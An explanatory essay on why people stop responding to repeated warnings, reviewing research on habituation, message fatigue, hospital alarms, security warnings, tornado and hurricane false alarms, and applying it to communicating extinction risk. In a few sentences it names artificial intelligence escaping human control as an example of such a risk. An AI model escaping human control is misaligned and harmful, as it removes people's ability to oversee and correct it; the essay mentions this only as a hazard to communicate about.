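# Why people stop responding to alarming warnings, and how to tell the public about extinction risk

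## What does it mean to be desensitised to a warning?

Extinction risk is the chance that some event, such as an engineered pandemic or artificial intelligence escaping human control, kills all humans. Existential risk also includes outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently and severely loses its power or its prospects. People who take these risks seriously usually want the public to do so too, but the public has already heard many warnings about these and other dangers. One possible result is desensitisation, in which people respond less strongly to a warning because they have heard earlier ones.

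A warning about extinction risk can fail by being too weak or too strong. Readers pass over a statement that advanced AI "may pose significant risks" because it resembles the small print on any new product. A statement that AI could kill everyone resembles hype, and readers who have met hype before discount it. The two failures look the same to the writer, because readers do nothing in either case. The obvious reaction is to make the next warning stronger, which may help if people had not noticed the first one but will probably do harm if they had stopped believing such warnings.

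### Alarming and alarmist

A statement is alarming if it frightens the people who believe it, and alarmist only if it also claims more than the evidence supports. A doctor who tells a patient that a tumour is malignant alarms the patient, but is being alarmist only if the biopsy doesn't support the diagnosis. A claim that is stronger than its evidence is an overstatement, even if it is made calmly.

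Risbey (2008), in *The new climate discourse*, turned this distinction into a procedure. Climatologists disagreed about whether to describe climate change with words such as "catastrophic", "urgent", "irreversible" and "worse than previously thought". Risbey took six of these expressions and assessed whether the conventional meaning of each was consistent with the science, inconsistent with it or ambiguous. On balance, the terms were consistent with the science. Because the procedure judges a word by its ordinary meaning, a term that specialists use safely among themselves could still be inconsistent with the science for an audience that takes it to mean something stronger.

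Risbey also looked at why the climatologists disagreed. They argued about urgency and tone partly because they disagreed about how, and how fast, ice sheets break down under sustained warming. The same is likely to hold for extinction risk, where the evidence is thinner and experts dispute it more. Two people with very different estimates of the probability of extinction will disagree about whether a given sentence is alarmist, and no rule of style can settle that disagreement.

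### From hearing to acting

Even an accurate and well-judged warning leads to action only after several steps. Mileti and Peek (2000), in *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, reviewed decades of disaster research and described these steps as a sequence. A person hears the warning, understands it (attaches some meaning to it, which may not be the intended one), believes it, recognises that it applies to them, decides what to do and then does it. Most people also look for confirmation from neighbours, relatives or the news, and they repeat the sequence with each new piece of information.

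Responses to a text message about tap water show how people can drop out at each of these points. In Bærum, a municipality near Oslo, the health authorities advise residents to boil water for drinking and cooking during the 24 hours after any supply outage longer than half an hour. *Compliance with water advisories after water outages in Norway* (Hyllestad, Veneti and colleagues, 2019) reports on a survey of people the municipality had texted this advice in 2017, and on two small focus groups.

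A third of the 611 people who answered did not remember receiving any such message. Parents in one focus group said the important texts were easy to miss because the municipality sent other information from the same number.

People who remember a warning may still not understand it. Of those who remembered a message, 65% knew that it had included advice to boil the water. Some focus-group members did not think "recommendation" meant strong advice, and some of the older ones were unsure exactly how to boil the water. Using numbers does not prevent misunderstanding. Mileti and Peek note that some people take a 50% probability as almost certain and others as rather unlikely.

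Some people receive a warning but don't believe it. Of the people who knew about the advice to boil their water and did not follow it, 28% said that the water looked clear, which made the text message hard to believe.

Another 9% of this group thought they were very unlikely to fall ill, and 5% said they generally drank little tap water.

*Confirming.* Whether people follow a warning depends heavily on what others do. *Does the public receive and adhere to boil water advisory recommendations?* (Jones-Bitton, Gustafson and colleagues, 2016) cites a Dutch study in which people were far more likely to comply when someone else in the household was complying. A resident who sees a partner fill a glass from the tap may take it as a sign that the water is safe and ignore the advisory.

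Some people reached the last step, acting on the warning, but forgot to boil their water (6% of those who did not boil). Jones-Bitton and colleagues also list inconvenience as a reason, drawing on earlier research. But 45% of those who did not boil had stored clean water beforehand, so they had not failed to act.

In Bærum, 49% of respondents ended up drinking safely, if stored, boiled and bottled water all count as safe. The true figure may well be lower, because only 22% of the people invited took part and they were unusually well educated. Of those who remembered any message, 69% recalled one or two in the past year and only 2% recalled more than five, so weariness with repeated warnings can explain very little of why about half the respondents did not drink safely.

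Some of these hurdles are worse for warnings of human extinction. Mileti and Peek say a public warning should state the hazard, the location, the time, what to do, and the source. A typical warning about AI and extinction names a hazard and a source, but it gives no location, at best a vague time, and little guidance that an ordinary listener could follow right away. People may therefore hear the warning, and even believe it, but fail to take the next step even the first time they hear it. Mileti and Peek argue that the same principles hold across hazards as different as floods, earthquakes and toxic chemicals, but those are all local events that people can try to escape. Applying the sequence to extinction is an extrapolation, but it is useful for identifying the step at which a warning failed.

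### What looks like desensitisation

The Star's *The alarms that cried wolf* (2026) describes a resident of a Malaysian high-rise who heard the fire alarm at four in the morning. She opened her door and saw that none of her neighbours were leaving. She checked the residents' Facebook group and looked for smoke through the corridor windows. A security guard told her it was probably a false alarm, and she went back to bed. In the same article, the head of the fire service warns of alarm fatigue, a term from hospitals for when people who hear many alarms respond to them slowly or not at all.

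Her behaviour fits that description, but it also fits what people do when they have heard no alarms before. Disaster researchers call this search for confirmation milling, and according to the National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) it occurs whatever the hazard, the technology or the source of the warning. In *Smoke Alarms and the Human Response*, Ball and Dadswell (2023) recount an experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where people sat waiting. Of those who sat alone, 75% reported it, compared with 38% of those who sat with other unsuspecting participants and 10% of those whose companions were confederates told to stay passive. The groups differed in their company and not in their history of alarms, so a very weak response can appear the first time people meet a sign of danger.

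Three other conditions are easy to mistake for desensitisation. The simplest is never having been alarmed by the warning in the first place. In Joplin, Missouri, where a tornado killed 159 people in May 2011, several residents told investigators that storms always missed the town, as if it had a protective bubble around it. People who believe this can be indifferent to sirens without having heard many of them.

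Other people have good reason to disbelieve a warning. Joplin's emergency managers sounded the sirens both for approaching tornadoes and for thunderstorm winds above 75 miles an hour, so a resident who heard a siren was right not to assume a tornado was coming. In the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, Jones-Bitton and colleagues counted 215 boil-water advisories in one year, of which 8.8% followed a failed microbiological test. Most of the rest were issued because disinfection was missing or faulty. Those advisories were sensible precautions, but they also gave residents reason to think any one notice was less dire than it sounded.

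Some people believe a warning but do not act on it. In the same province, 74% of those who had lived under an advisory said they boiled their drinking water, and 56% said they boiled the water they used to brush their teeth. Because the notice was the same in both cases, effort or a guess that a mouthful does no harm probably explains the gap better than doubt about the notice does.

| Condition | Response to the first warning | Response after many warnings | What might change it |
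|---|---|---|---|
| Never moved | Weak | Still weak | A reason to see the danger as one's own |
| Disbelief on good grounds | Weak, even in a newcomer who knows the facts | Rises or falls with the evidence | Better evidence |
| Belief without action | Concern, but little action | Much the same | An action that is easy and seems to work |
| Desensitisation | Stronger | Weaker, with the danger and the evidence unchanged | Depends on how it came about |

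If earlier warnings have desensitised people, they must once have responded more strongly, and their response must fall as exposure rises while the danger and the evidence for it stay the same. To show this, a researcher needs a measurement from before people had heard many warnings, and then either later measurements of the same people or a comparison of groups randomly assigned to hear few warnings or many. The researcher also has to measure belief, worry and action separately, because one can change without the others. A single opinion poll showing that few people worry about extinction from AI meets none of these conditions.

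Mileti and Peek found that hearing a warning repeatedly generally makes people more likely to respond, and that many wait for a second, third or fourth official message before they do anything. After Mount St. Helens first became active, most people in the area checked the radio at least four times a day for weeks.

### How well the evidence meets the test

The best-known case of apparent desensitisation only partly passes the test. The National Weather Service's *NWS Central Region Service Assessment* (2011) drew on interviews with 54 residents after the Joplin tornado. Most had not taken shelter at the first siren. An overwhelming number said that sirens went off all the time and that they were used to them, and the investigators called them "desensitized or complacent". Twenty-seven minutes after the first siren, the emergency manager broke with the usual practice and sounded the sirens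 again, and many residents said the second siren made them take shelter.

If a routine signal had dulled people's response, we would expect them to respond again when the signal changed. We would expect the same if they knew that the sirens normally sounded once and drew the right conclusion from hearing them twice. Nobody had recorded how residents behaved in earlier years, so the evidence of a decline is what they inferred about themselves a couple of weeks after a catastrophe.

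Other researchers have tried to follow the response over time. *Desensitization to Fear-Inducing COVID-19 Health News on Twitter* (Stevens, Oh and Taylor, 2021) compared the anxiety in 1,465 news articles and their accompanying tweets with the American death toll over 11 months. This design improves on the Joplin study by including the size of the danger. If fear fades while deaths climb, it is much harder to explain the change as a sensible response to the risk. The evidence is still not conclusive, because the people tweeting in month eleven may not be the same people who tweeted in month one, and by then everyone had learned something about their own chances.

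Surveying the same people more than once can give the opposite result from a single survey. *On the Impact of Chronic Message Fatigue on Informational and Behavioral Outcomes* (2026) reports two surveys of the same American adults about messages on COVID-19 and influenza vaccines. In the second survey, people who reported more exposure also reported more fatigue, which on its own might suggest that exposure causes fatigue. Yet exposure at the time of the first survey predicted *less* fatigue at the second. This reversal is uncertain, because the sample shrank from 601 people to 305 and the most fatigued may have been the ones who dropped out. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about single surveys, which most of this research relies on.

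### Three routes to a weaker response

Mackie (2011), in *Crying Wolf*, reviewed the literature on "warning fatigue" for an Australian bushfire research centre and found it contradictory. Some authors called warning fatigue a myth but also described publics that had grown complacent after too many warnings, and there was no agreed way to measure it. Part of the problem may be that the term covers several processes that need different treatment.

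Habituation happens when people respond less to a stimulus because it is repeated without consequence. It can happen even if they have no opinion of the sender, and changing the signal may restore their response.

Message fatigue means being tired of hearing about a subject, whether or not the messages are true. According to the review *No more messages*, researchers mostly measure it by asking people about overexposure, redundancy, exhaustion and boredom. The natural remedy is to say less or to say something new.

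The cry-wolf effect is a loss of belief in later warnings because earlier ones proved false. It can be reasonable, and then it overlaps with disbelief on good grounds. It differs in that a newcomer who had missed the earlier warnings would not share it. A new siren tone will not help people affected this way, who need fewer false warnings and an explanation of the ones they had. A fire-safety specialist quoted by The Star thinks one of the worst mistakes a building's managers can make is to announce that an alarm was false and say nothing more.

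Sometimes people mistake a true alarm for a false one. In what Mackie takes to be the original version of "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", the boy sees a wolf each time he calls. The villagers come running, but their noise scares the wolf away before they see it, so they go home believing that he lied.

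## How does repetition wear out a warning?

Habituation is the simplest of these processes and the one researchers understand best. *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates* describes a standard example, in which a cat turns its head when a bell rings but turns less often and less far as the ringing continues. The cat hasn't gone deaf, since the first relay in its auditory system still produces the same electrical activity, and its neck muscles aren't tired, since a different stimulus still makes it turn.

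### The rules of habituation

In 1966 the neuroscientists Thompson and Spencer described nine characteristics of habituation. Rankin and colleagues revised the list in 2009 and added a tenth. A Florida State University course handout, *Characteristics of Habituation*, briefly lists the original nine, and *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* (Lloyd, Medina and colleagues, 2014) reproduces the revised list.

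The response shrinks with repetition, usually along a negative exponential curve, so the first few repetitions cause most of the decline and later ones bring the response down to a floor. As an invented example, suppose each repetition removes a fifth of the response remaining above that floor. After three repetitions, about half of the original response above the floor is left (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and after ten, about a tenth.

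If the stimulus stops for a while, the response at least partly recovers. But each new round of repetition weakens it faster than the last, and continuing to repeat the stimulus after the response has reached its lowest level can delay recovery. Pausing a worn-out warning therefore helps, but it helps less each time if the sender then resumes the same repetition.

The response to a stimulus declines faster when the stimulus is frequent or weak. A very intense stimulus may produce no noticeable decline.

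Habituation also spreads to similar stimuli, but a sufficiently different sound can still get a response when the old one no longer does. A change can even revive the response to the old stimulus. If a mouse runs in front of the cat and the bell then rings again, the cat may turn towards the bell as it did at first. Psychologists call this dishabituation. The effect weakens with repetition, so after the cat has seen enough mice, it goes back to ignoring the bell.

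Repetition can also strengthen a response, an effect called sensitisation. In Carnation, Washington, where a dam-failure siren has gone off by mistake eight times, Nautilus describes a resident who now leaves town every Wednesday to avoid hearing the routine test.

### Alarms in hospitals

Hospital monitors are almost ideal for producing habituation, because their alarms are frequent, sound much alike and usually mean nothing; a patient brushing their teeth can set one off. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers all 2,558,760 alarms recorded in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. Most were silent text messages, but 187 per bed per day made a sound, or about one every eight minutes. Nurse scientists compared 12,671 of the abnormal heart rhythm alarms with the patients' other readings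 and judged 88.8% of them false.

Drew and colleagues also describe a death that the press reported in 2010. The monitor had sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them.

To test whether frequent false alarms slow people's responses, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours at a children's hospital in Philadelphia (*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, 2015). They called an alarm actionable if it was correct and either led to treatment or a consultation or should have. Of the alarms about patients' condition, 12.9% were actionable in intensive care and 1.0% on the general ward.

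The researchers then timed how long the nurse took to come and look when a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room. They compared these times with the number of nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

| Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three-quarters answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three-quarters answered within |
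|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, the median response took ten times as long after 80 or more nonactionable alarms as after fewer than 30. On the ward, the median hardly changed, but the slow responses became much slower. Few of the responses measured were in the highest-exposure groups (27 in intensive care and 58 on the ward). A statistical model fitted to all the data gives a smaller proportional rise in response time in intensive care, from 2.8 to 8.5 minutes, and a rise from 7.7 to 15.6 minutes on the ward.

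Bonafide and colleagues could not adjust for workload, so the nurses may have been slow simply because they were busy. A less worrying explanation is that a nurse may have worked out from the same patient's earlier alarms that the child's sensor was loose, and so had good reason to disbelieve the next one.

A larger study led by Bonafide, published in 2017, suggests that nurses do sort alarms in this way. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable. Nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to an alarm for a lethal heart rhythm and 10.4 minutes to respond to others, so they had not stopped noticing alarms altogether. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*, nurses were also faster if they had already answered an alarm that needed intervention, and if they had less than a year's experience. The newcomers' speed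 may mean that alarms wear nurses down over years, and the researchers suggested that long-term exposure might matter more than recent exposure. Alternatively, experienced nurses may be better at guessing which alarms can wait.

### Warnings on screens

Security warnings on computers are easier to experiment with, because the researcher can decide who sees which warning and how often. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while they looked at such warnings. Activity in the visual processing areas fell sharply by the second viewing and kept falling. It fell much less when the warning was "polymorphic", meaning that its appearance changed between viewings.

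In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed 15 people over five days. Each day they lay in a brain scanner and saw 20 unchanging warnings four times each. They also saw 20 others in four versions, with an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. As the week went on, their brains responded less to the warnings and their eyes stopped at fewer points on the screen. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. Varying the warnings slowed the decline but did not improve the overnight recovery.

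People may look less closely at a warning and still obey it, so the researchers also ran a field experiment. For three weeks, 102 students tried out phone apps from what they believed was an independent app store. The researchers told them never to install an app that asked for any of four risky permissions, such as recording audio at any time, and said they could lose course credit for reviewing too many such apps. The students saw about five permission warnings a day. One randomly chosen group always saw the same warning design, and the other saw a design that changed.

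Both groups at first refused 87% of the risky apps. By the end, students who saw an unchanging warning refused 55%, while those who saw a varied one refused 76%.

This study meets the test for desensitisation better than the siren or Twitter studies do. Students in both groups could see that installing a risky app did them no obvious harm, so learning this cannot easily explain the 21-point gap between the groups. It may explain part of the decline that remained even when the warnings varied.

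After the three weeks, the students still rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6.03 out of 7 on average. They apparently still believed in the danger even as they clicked past more and more of the warnings about it. If the same happens with other warnings, a survey of beliefs could miss that people are increasingly ignoring them.

The researchers changed the set of designs every four days to keep them novel, so it is unclear how long any one set would have kept working.

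### Growing tired of the subject

People can habituate to a warning without knowing it, so Vance and colleagues consider self-reports useless for measuring habituation. People can report message fatigue because it is a feeling.

The usual questionnaire for measuring message fatigue comes from *Message Fatigue* (2017), by So, Kim and Cohen. *Tailoring dengue health communication*, which adapts it for Chinese respondents, explains that some of its questions concern the messages and others concern the listener's reaction to them. In a 2018 study of messages about obesity, Kim and So linked this fatigue to inattention in some listeners and to active resistance, which psychologists call reactance, in others.

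People experience reactance when they feel that a message threatens their freedom to choose. *Development of a rating scale for measuring resistance to persuasive health messages* distinguishes reactance from apathy and notes that resistance can produce a boomerang effect, in which people move away from what the message recommends. A livelier version of a warning might reach someone who has stopped listening out of apathy, but it could make someone who already feels pushed resist harder.

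The questionnaire can also pick up things other than fatigue. *The Relationship between Future Anxiety Due to COVID-19 and Vigilance* asked people whether they were "burned out from hearing that COVID-19 is a serious problem". Someone who had always thought the danger was exaggerated might well agree, even after hearing few messages. On a seven-point scale, respondents' fatigue averaged 4.20 and their willingness to keep taking precautions averaged 5.30, so a population can be fairly weary and still quite willing to act.

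People do not tire after a fixed number of messages. In *'Cough and sneeze into your elbow'*, a field study of advice on respiratory viruses, men's intention to comply was highest if they had seen the messages once or twice, while women's was higher after more exposure. The researchers tentatively suggest that men may feel reactance sooner, but they did not test this.

### Competition from other problems

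Interest in a danger can also fade because something else takes its place. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first, experts worry about a problem but the public pays little attention. Then some event alarms people, and they become eager to solve it. In the third stage, they realise what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest then declines as some people become discouraged, others find the subject too threatening to think about, and others get bored. By this time, another problem has usually begun to alarm the public. In the final stage, the old issue gets little attention, and only occasionally, for a long time.

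Repeated warnings play only a small part in Downs's account. People lose interest mainly because they have learned how much they would have to give up to act, so describing the danger in a new way would not do much to bring them back. Downs also thought that an issue that had been through the cycle generally kept more attention than it had before, partly because the institutions created during the enthusiastic stage survived.

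The "finite pool of worry" is the stronger claim that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they worry more about one danger, they worry less about others. The psychologist Elke Weber, who did much to popularise the idea, cited farmers in Argentina whose concern about political risks fell as their concern about the climate rose, although the political risks had not changed.

The COVID-19 pandemic was an unusually good test of the theory because a new and frightening danger arrived almost everywhere at once. If the theory is right, people should have become less worried about climate change.

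*COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry in 2019 to 2021 Twitter discussions* (Smirnov and Hsieh, 2022) reports that people tweeted less about climate change when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher. Smirnov and Hsieh took this as support for the finite pool of worry theory. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen and colleagues, 2021) reports surveys of the same British residents before the pandemic and in June 2020, which found little sign that concern about the climate had diminished.

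These results are compatible if attention ran short but worry didn't. Someone who spends the evening reading about a virus has less time to post about the climate but may be just as worried about it. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses* (Sisco et al., 2023) found support for a limited pool of attention but not for a limited pool of worry. People who became more worried about COVID-19 tended to become more worried about other dangers too. So when a warning drops out of the news during another crisis, the people who believed it probably still do.

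### Two alarms that never switched off

The American government introduced a colour-coded terrorism alert in 2002 and replaced it in 2011. The scale ran from green to red, and the national level never fell below yellow, the middle colour, which meant an "elevated" risk. Rainford and Greenberg write in Policy Options that the government abandoned the system because barely anyone paid attention to it, and that people had adapted to a threat level that stayed high for years.

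They may be right, but they cite no measurements. Mackie complains that people treat warning fatigue as conventional wisdom, and the colour-coded alert is a good example. Most people may never have acted on the alert, since residents can't learn where or when an attack might come from a single colour for a whole country. Ignoring it could also have been sensible, because a colour that hadn't changed since the day before gave people no new information.

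The Doomsday Clock has run for much longer. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* introduced it in 1947, at seven minutes to midnight, to symbolize how close humanity is to destroying itself. The *Bulletin* set it to 89 seconds in January 2025 and to 85 seconds in January 2026, the closest to midnight it has ever been.

People seem likely to habituate to the Clock. The image stays the same, the announcement usually comes in January, and after the 2020, 2023, 2025 and 2026 settings, newspapers could report that it had never been closer to midnight. The hand also can't move much closer. In 1991, at the end of the Cold War, the *Bulletin* moved it back seven minutes, to seventeen minutes to midnight. Now even a move all the way to midnight would be less than a minute and a half.

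These are reasons to expect the public's response to fade, but they don't show that it has. The settings record what the *Bulletin*'s experts thought, not how the public reacted. News coverage would not settle the question either, because editors may print the story every January out of routine while readers skip it.

### From beeps to arguments

At each bed the San Francisco nurses tended, an alarm sounded about every eight minutes, and the students using the app store saw about five warnings a day. Most people hear warnings of human extinction much less often. By the classic rules, they should habituate more slowly, and they have time to recover between warnings. But a sentence on a screen is a weak stimulus, however terrible its meaning, and people habituate quickly to weak stimuli.

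Unlike a beep, an argument also has content, which can be new each time. The part that repeats is mostly the presentation, such as a picture of a menacing robot or a headline about the end of humanity. Readers may recognise the presentation and stop reading, much as the students stopped taking in the permission warnings even though the listed permissions varied. The laboratory findings probably apply best here, which is a reason to change the presentation from time to time.

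Changing a warning is riskier for a speaker than for a software designer. A designer can give a security warning a red background without making it less accurate, but a speaker who has to sound new every time will be tempted to make larger claims. If dishabituation works on audiences as it does on cats, each new shock will also have less effect than the last. New evidence, or a decision that the audience can influence, gives people a better reason to listen again.

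These findings apply least well to extinction warnings on the question of whether people are right to stop responding. *Habituation as optimal filtering* describes the sensitive plant *Mimosa*, which folds its leaflets when touched. Folding interferes with photosynthesis, so the plant does well to reopen during rain, when touches are frequent and harmless. Treating a repeated stimulus as harmless is a good rule for an organism that meets many stimuli and survives the occasional bad one. Nurses also get feedback from experience, and those who had recently met a real emergency responded faster. Smaller AI accidents might give the public some feedback, but nobody can live through an extinction and learn from it. Every extinction warning so far has gone unfulfilled, which would be true if the risk were negligible and also if it were large and humanity had been lucky. People could therefore habituate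 to a true warning as easily as to a false one.

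## Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning?

Unlike habituation, the cry-wolf effect involves a loss of trust in whoever sends the warning, and officials worry about it. *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing by Mackie, reports that as Hurricane Sandy approached the United States in 2012, the National Weather Service urged anyone who thought the storm was over-hyped to err on the side of caution.

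Forecasters measure false alarms with the false alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by the event. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) puts the ratio at about 75% for American tornado warnings. Yet many people who live with these warnings still take shelter, so the effect can't be as simple as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf.

### In the laboratory

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz was the first to study the effect thoroughly, in *Cry Wolf* (1984). In these experiments, people waited for an electric shock, and Breznitz looked at how a false alarm changed their fear and their efforts to protect themselves when the next threat came. False alarms strongly and reliably reduced the credibility of later warnings. In one version, three successive warnings led up to the shock, and participants had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who acted did so as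 soon as the first warning began. A decision made that early depends heavily on trust in the warning, because people have no other information yet.

A more recent experiment used a milder danger. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. They saw a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid, and paid a large penalty if they left the roads untreated and the temperature fell below freezing. The researchers varied how often the aid recommended salt on nights that stayed above freezing.

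People made worse decisions when the false alarm rate was very high, as the cry-wolf effect predicts, but also when it was very low. One likely reason is that a freeze-warning system can avoid nearly all false alarms only by failing to warn of some nights that do freeze. Lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference to whether people followed the advice. People followed the advice more and made better decisions when the forecast included a probability.

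### Tornadoes

The economists Simmons and Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in areas with higher false alarm ratios, after allowing for factors such as the tornado's strength and the length of advance warning. When the ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas), expected deaths were 12–29% higher and expected injuries were 14–32% higher.

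These effects are large, but casualty figures don't show how people responded to the warnings. Forecasters may also issue more false alarms where tornadoes are harder to detect, and those tornadoes could be deadlier for other reasons.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned households within about a month of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings and completed 804 interviews. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves. In their statistical model, each ten-percentage-point increase in the ratio lowered the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%.

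The residents did not seem to know about the false alarms. About 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although the official ratio was above 50% in most of the areas. A person's rating also did not predict whether they took action. False alarms may have made residents less likely to respond without changing their stated beliefs, much as the students in the app-store experiment clicked past warnings about a danger that still concerned them. But the 804 people lived in only about 17 areas, which differed in many other ways, including how violent the tornado was, and only 11% of the households sampled took part. Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution about the result.

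Lim and colleagues then surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States in 2016 and found no such pattern. On average, respondents thought that 39% of local tornado warnings were false alarms, while the true figure for their counties averaged 87–88%, and the two were uncorrelated. Neither the true ratio nor the number of warnings in the county predicted whether people said they had taken protective action. People who *believed* that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report having acted.

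Lim and colleagues asked people how a false alarm would affect them, and 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions. But 44% said they would be more critical of future warnings, and 38% said they would second-guess them. Some must have agreed with both kinds of statement, which is not necessarily a contradiction, because a person can be critical of a warning and still take shelter.

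The null result has weaknesses too. Respondents described their own past behaviour, in some cases long afterwards. About 30% of them lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been a false alarm. With so few counties where warnings were reliable to compare against, the survey could easily have missed a real effect.

### Hurricanes

In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical coastal evacuations for two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran. Both came ashore in North Carolina instead. The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter interviewed residents less than two weeks after Fran, and Dow described the results in a 1998 talk. Of the residents surveyed in two South Carolina towns, 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran.

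An unnecessary evacuation clearly hadn't stopped people from leaving again. But Fran was the stronger storm, so the rise in evacuations doesn't rule out a cry-wolf effect. Even more people might have left if Bertha hadn't come first. The reasons people gave are better evidence. About a fifth said they would not evacuate next time, and only a few of them mentioned the storms that had missed. Most of this group thought their homes were safe, and 81% had stayed home for both hurricanes anyway.

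Dow concluded that the false alarms had hardly changed people's decisions but had significantly reduced the credibility of officials. When asked for the most reliable source of information, 15–18% of residents named the Weather Channel, a television station, and 6–8% named the governor's office. Of those who said that their next decision would depend on circumstances, fewer than 2% said it would depend on orders from officials. A single survey can't show how much of this distrust existed beforehand, but the results suggest that people can stop trusting whoever issues a warning and still take the danger seriously.

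### Why the studies disagree

The findings probably differ in large part because some people had more information besides the warning than others did. Breznitz's participants had only the warning, so when it lost credibility they had no other reason to act. Residents of the South Carolina coast could watch the storm's track on television and judge the danger for themselves. There, a false alarm can greatly reduce trust in officials without making people less likely to evacuate the next time.

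The studies also measure different things. A person may feel less fear and still take shelter, or remember taking shelter more promptly than they did. Surveys of residents leave out people killed by tornadoes, and if false alarms led even a few people to ignore a deadly warning, the effect could appear in casualty figures but not in a survey. The number of false alarms also matters. South Carolina had two in one summer, while some of the counties in the tornado studies had years of them. In her briefing, Mackie distinguishes a single false alarm, which usually does little harm if people understand why it happened, from a long series.

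People do not agree on what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen, and 35% described a warning with no good grounds, in some cases a lie. About 7% thought of a test or a malfunction. A few said there was no such thing as a false alarm for tornadoes. The official false alarm ratio doesn't distinguish near misses from mistakes, but residents may resent only the mistakes.

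False alarms sometimes make people ignore the next warning, but far from always. The evidence for this cry-wolf effect is strongest where false alarms are very frequent and people have no other source of information. That combination is worrying for warnings about extinction, because the public can't check for themselves whether an AI system is about to escape human control.

### Bare advice and stated odds

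LeClerc and Joslyn's finding about probabilities suggests that the form of a warning may affect how much people trust later warnings after a false alarm. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested this with 240 students who each played 100 rounds of a simple game. In each round, the student either paid a fixed cost or risked losing 100 tokens. The chance of the loss varied between rounds and averaged 50%.

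Half the students could pay 75 tokens to avoid losing 100. At an even chance of loss, the sensible default was to take the risk, unless the chance rose above 75%. This version resembles a disaster warning, which asks people to take a burdensome precaution that they would normally skip. The other students could pay 25 tokens, so their sensible default was to pay, unless the chance of loss fell below 25%.

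Some students saw the probability for each round, some saw advice ("take the cost" or "take the risk"), some saw both and some saw neither. The table shows how often each group made the better choice.

| Forecast shown | Left the default when they should: cost 75 | Left the default when they should: cost 25 | Kept to the default when they should: cost 75 | Kept to the default when they should: cost 25 |
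|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 22% | 28% | 77% | 70% |
| Advice only | 62% | 68% | 86% | 87% |
| Probability only | 88% | 94% | 81% | 78% |
| Both | 82% | 91% | 83% | 83% |

Plain advice worked slightly better than giving the probability for telling people to carry on as usual, but giving the probability worked much better for getting them to do something unusual, by 26 percentage points in both versions of the game.

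False alarms explain at least part of that gap. The more often a forecast had turned out wrong, the less willing students were to leave the default when the next forecast called for it. This happened with every kind of forecast, but more with bare advice. By Bolton and Katok's statistical model, each additional wrong forecast lowered the odds of following such a call by roughly 9% if the student saw only advice, and by roughly 5% if the student saw the probability. (Their count of wrong forecasts includes reassurances that proved mistaken, so it is broader than the usual meaning of a false alarm.)

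A student who sees an 80% chance of loss, pays, and then learns that no loss would have occurred has seen an outcome that should happen one time in five, while a student who was only told to pay knows just that the advice was wrong. The instructions had explained that good advice would sometimes turn out badly, but this general caution evidently helped less than giving the probability in each round. In a second experiment, the researchers also explained how the advice was calculated, and found little evidence that the explanation could replace the probability.

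Students in the game could learn from a hundred quick results, which nobody will ever have for extinction. The game still shows why false certainty is easily discredited. Advice without a probability sounds like a prediction of one outcome, so any other outcome makes the adviser seem wrong.

### The boy who cried "5% chance of wolf"

*The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, retells the fable with an honest boy who shouts that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers come running, find nothing and call him an alarmist. The next day he repeats the warning, and only some of them come. On the third day nobody comes, and the wolf eats everyone.

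To work out how much the villagers should have doubted the boy, suppose a listener starts out thinking it equally likely that he is calibrated or worthless. If he is calibrated, a wolf appears 5% of the times he says "5%". If he is worthless, his shouts have nothing to do with wolves, and no wolf will come. Now suppose he gives ten independent 5% warnings and no wolf appears.

Ten quiet days are certain if the boy's warnings are worthless, and have a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, if he is calibrated and gives a 5% chance of a wolf each day. Suppose the listener initially thought these two possibilities equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence, the probability that the boy is calibrated is now 0.60 / (0.60 + 1), or about 37%. Ten misses in a row should make the listener somewhat more doubtful, but not enough to dismiss him.

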